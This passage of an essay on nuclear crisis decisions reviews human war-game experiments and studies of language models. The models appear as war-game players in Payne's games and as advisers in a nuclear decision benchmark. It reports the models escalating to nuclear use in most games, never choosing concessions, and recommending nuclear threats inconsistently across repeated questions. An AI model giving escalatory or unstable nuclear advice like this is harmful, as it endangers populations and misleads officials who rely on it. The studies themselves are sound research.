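- its own system had a weakness, and it could not hack the enemy's;
- neither applied.

Schneider and her colleagues found that vulnerability to hacking gave teams no immediate incentive to fire early. Many strategists expect this vulnerability to be the main danger, because a government that might lose its ability to retaliate has a reason to launch before it does. Vulnerable teams tended to protect themselves by letting lower-ranking commanders launch or by relying on automation. Teams that could hack the enemy took more risks. They put nuclear forces on alert and planned more aggressive counterforce campaigns because they were overconfident about what the hacking would achieve.

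This result fits only part of Schelling's model of surprise attack. In that model, a country's threshold for striking first falls if a weakness in its own command increases its loss from being struck first, or if the ability to hack the enemy reduces its loss from going first. The players reacted more aggressively to being able to hack the enemy than to being vulnerable themselves. For the United States and China, this suggests that an American general who trusts a new cyber weapon may be a bigger problem than a Chinese general who fears it. Chinese fear could still cause an accidental war if Beijing responded with automation or looser control over launches.

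The finding about fear is less certain than the one about overconfidence because nuclear use is rare. About half of the 115 teams had a weakness. If it doubled their rate of nuclear use from 10 to 20 percent, roughly 12 of them would have used nuclear weapons instead of six, a gap that chance alone could produce. Differences in alerts and campaign plans are easier to detect.

The structure of the command system may also affect the risk of nuclear escalation. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that highly centralised command networks are efficient but can create incentives for deliberate escalation, while complicated ones make accidental escalation more likely.

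In early 2023 the think tank CSIS ran randomised crisis games for players with at least ten years of national security experience. The organisers varied what the players knew about a rival great power's adoption of AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that this had no observable effect on their strategy. The players may not have known what to do with the information.

### Games between AI models

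AI models can play war games more cheaply than people and without tiring. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne matched three language models against each other as leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

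| Share of its games in which the model reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Limited nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threats to strike cities or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

In 95 percent of the games, at least one side reached the level of limited nuclear use. That figure may slightly overstate how often weapons were used, because Payne's scale ranks threats against cities above limited use, so a side could pass that level without using a weapon. After one side took a nuclear step, the other de-escalated 25 percent of the time. The models never chose any of the eight concessions available to them, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender.

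GPT-5.2 reached limited nuclear use in 17 percent of its open-ended games, but in all of its games with a time limit. This resembles the game-theory result that a government is much harder to deter when it expects to lose by waiting.

The rules explain much of the violence. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, so a model that answered a nuclear strike with restraint lost ground. Threats against cities had little effect until someone had used a nuclear weapon. In the scenario about a surprise attack, Payne told both players that whoever struck first "will likely survive and dominate". Mutual destruction happened only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn, so a model that launched alone could win outright. The briefings described missiles that could survive an attack, but the loser never got to fire them. Payne's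 games therefore show what models do when a first strike works, which is the situation MAD is supposed to prevent.

Even so, all-out war happened only three times. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that two of the three came from a rule that sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more violent one. Both times GPT-5.2 had chosen a less violent action, and the game ended before it could respond. In the third case, Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

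Later games have the same gap. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a strategy game between pairs of models, 46 matches ended in a nuclear launch and eight in other ways. Mutual destruction is a possible outcome, but it never occurred because both sides moved in secret and the loser had no warning. A newer version can include a warning signal, which would make it a better test of deterrence. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), only one of the two countries has nuclear weapons, and launching them ends the game. The experiment tested the effect of language, and some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

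### What a model might tell a president

The largest test uses single questions instead of games. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios, half of them about crises. It varied the country and the wording and repeated each question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of answers and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent.

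Part of the difference from Payne's results comes from counting games instead of choices. His games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 choices by the two players. If each choice carried a 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 47 percent of the games would include nuclear use at least once. The rest of the difference probably comes from his scoring, the deadlines and an opponent who was also escalating.

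Andrew Reddie and Ankit Panda, who both work on war games with human players, warn against treating any of these results as evidence about leaders. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), they argue that the models were trained on a literature with much more about threats and resolve than about how to accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts for private meetings whose records are not in the models' training data.

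The results do matter for the advice leaders might receive. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but a staff officer could still ask a model to draft the options. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same crisis question five times, all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of the questions, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers and not in others, which an officer who asked only once would not see.

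The models recommended nuclear threats or use in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States, which may partly reflect real differences in doctrine. Jensen and colleagues did not put the questions to human experts, so their study doesn't show whether the models are more aggressive than the people they would advise. In an earlier US–China war game without nuclear options, Max Lamparth and his colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

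### Stakes, secrecy, allies and fear

Survey respondents could be bolder than a president because their choices put no city at risk, or they could find restraint easier because they can't lose a war by choosing it. War games reduce this problem by keeping players in a simulated crisis for hours with colleagues who argue back. Schelling recalled that players came to see a game as something that was real or could be. Panda and Reddie think games are valuable for how and why players reach their decisions, as well as for the decisions themselves.

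Experiments also give people information that a real government would not have. Respondents in the Iran study read how many people would die under each choice. An American president considering a strike on China would have only an estimate of how many of its missiles might survive, and the officials who provided it could be wrong. Every member of a team in the hacking game knew about the cyber weapon. In a real cabinet, secrecy would limit that knowledge to perhaps two or three people, and the others could not question whether the weapon worked.

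These studies mostly leave out allies. Jensen and colleagues deliberately excluded current alliances so that any country could fill either role, and the fixed answers they offered do not include consulting an ally or sending a private message. In a war over Taiwan, Japan might be under attack itself and might refuse the use of its bases, and a U.S. president would have to weigh that before taking any nuclear step.

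Fear is the hardest thing to reproduce in a war game or simulation. Payne thinks the intense fear that Kennedy and Khrushchev felt in 1962 helped hold them back, and that the models may lack anything like it. But in Schelling's story of the householder and the burglar, fear makes both men shoot. Researchers cannot ethically frighten people enough to find out which effect is stronger.

Surveys also report averages, but in the United States the president alone can order a nuclear launch. Even if 95 percent of people would hold back in a given crisis, the president could be among the other 5 percent.
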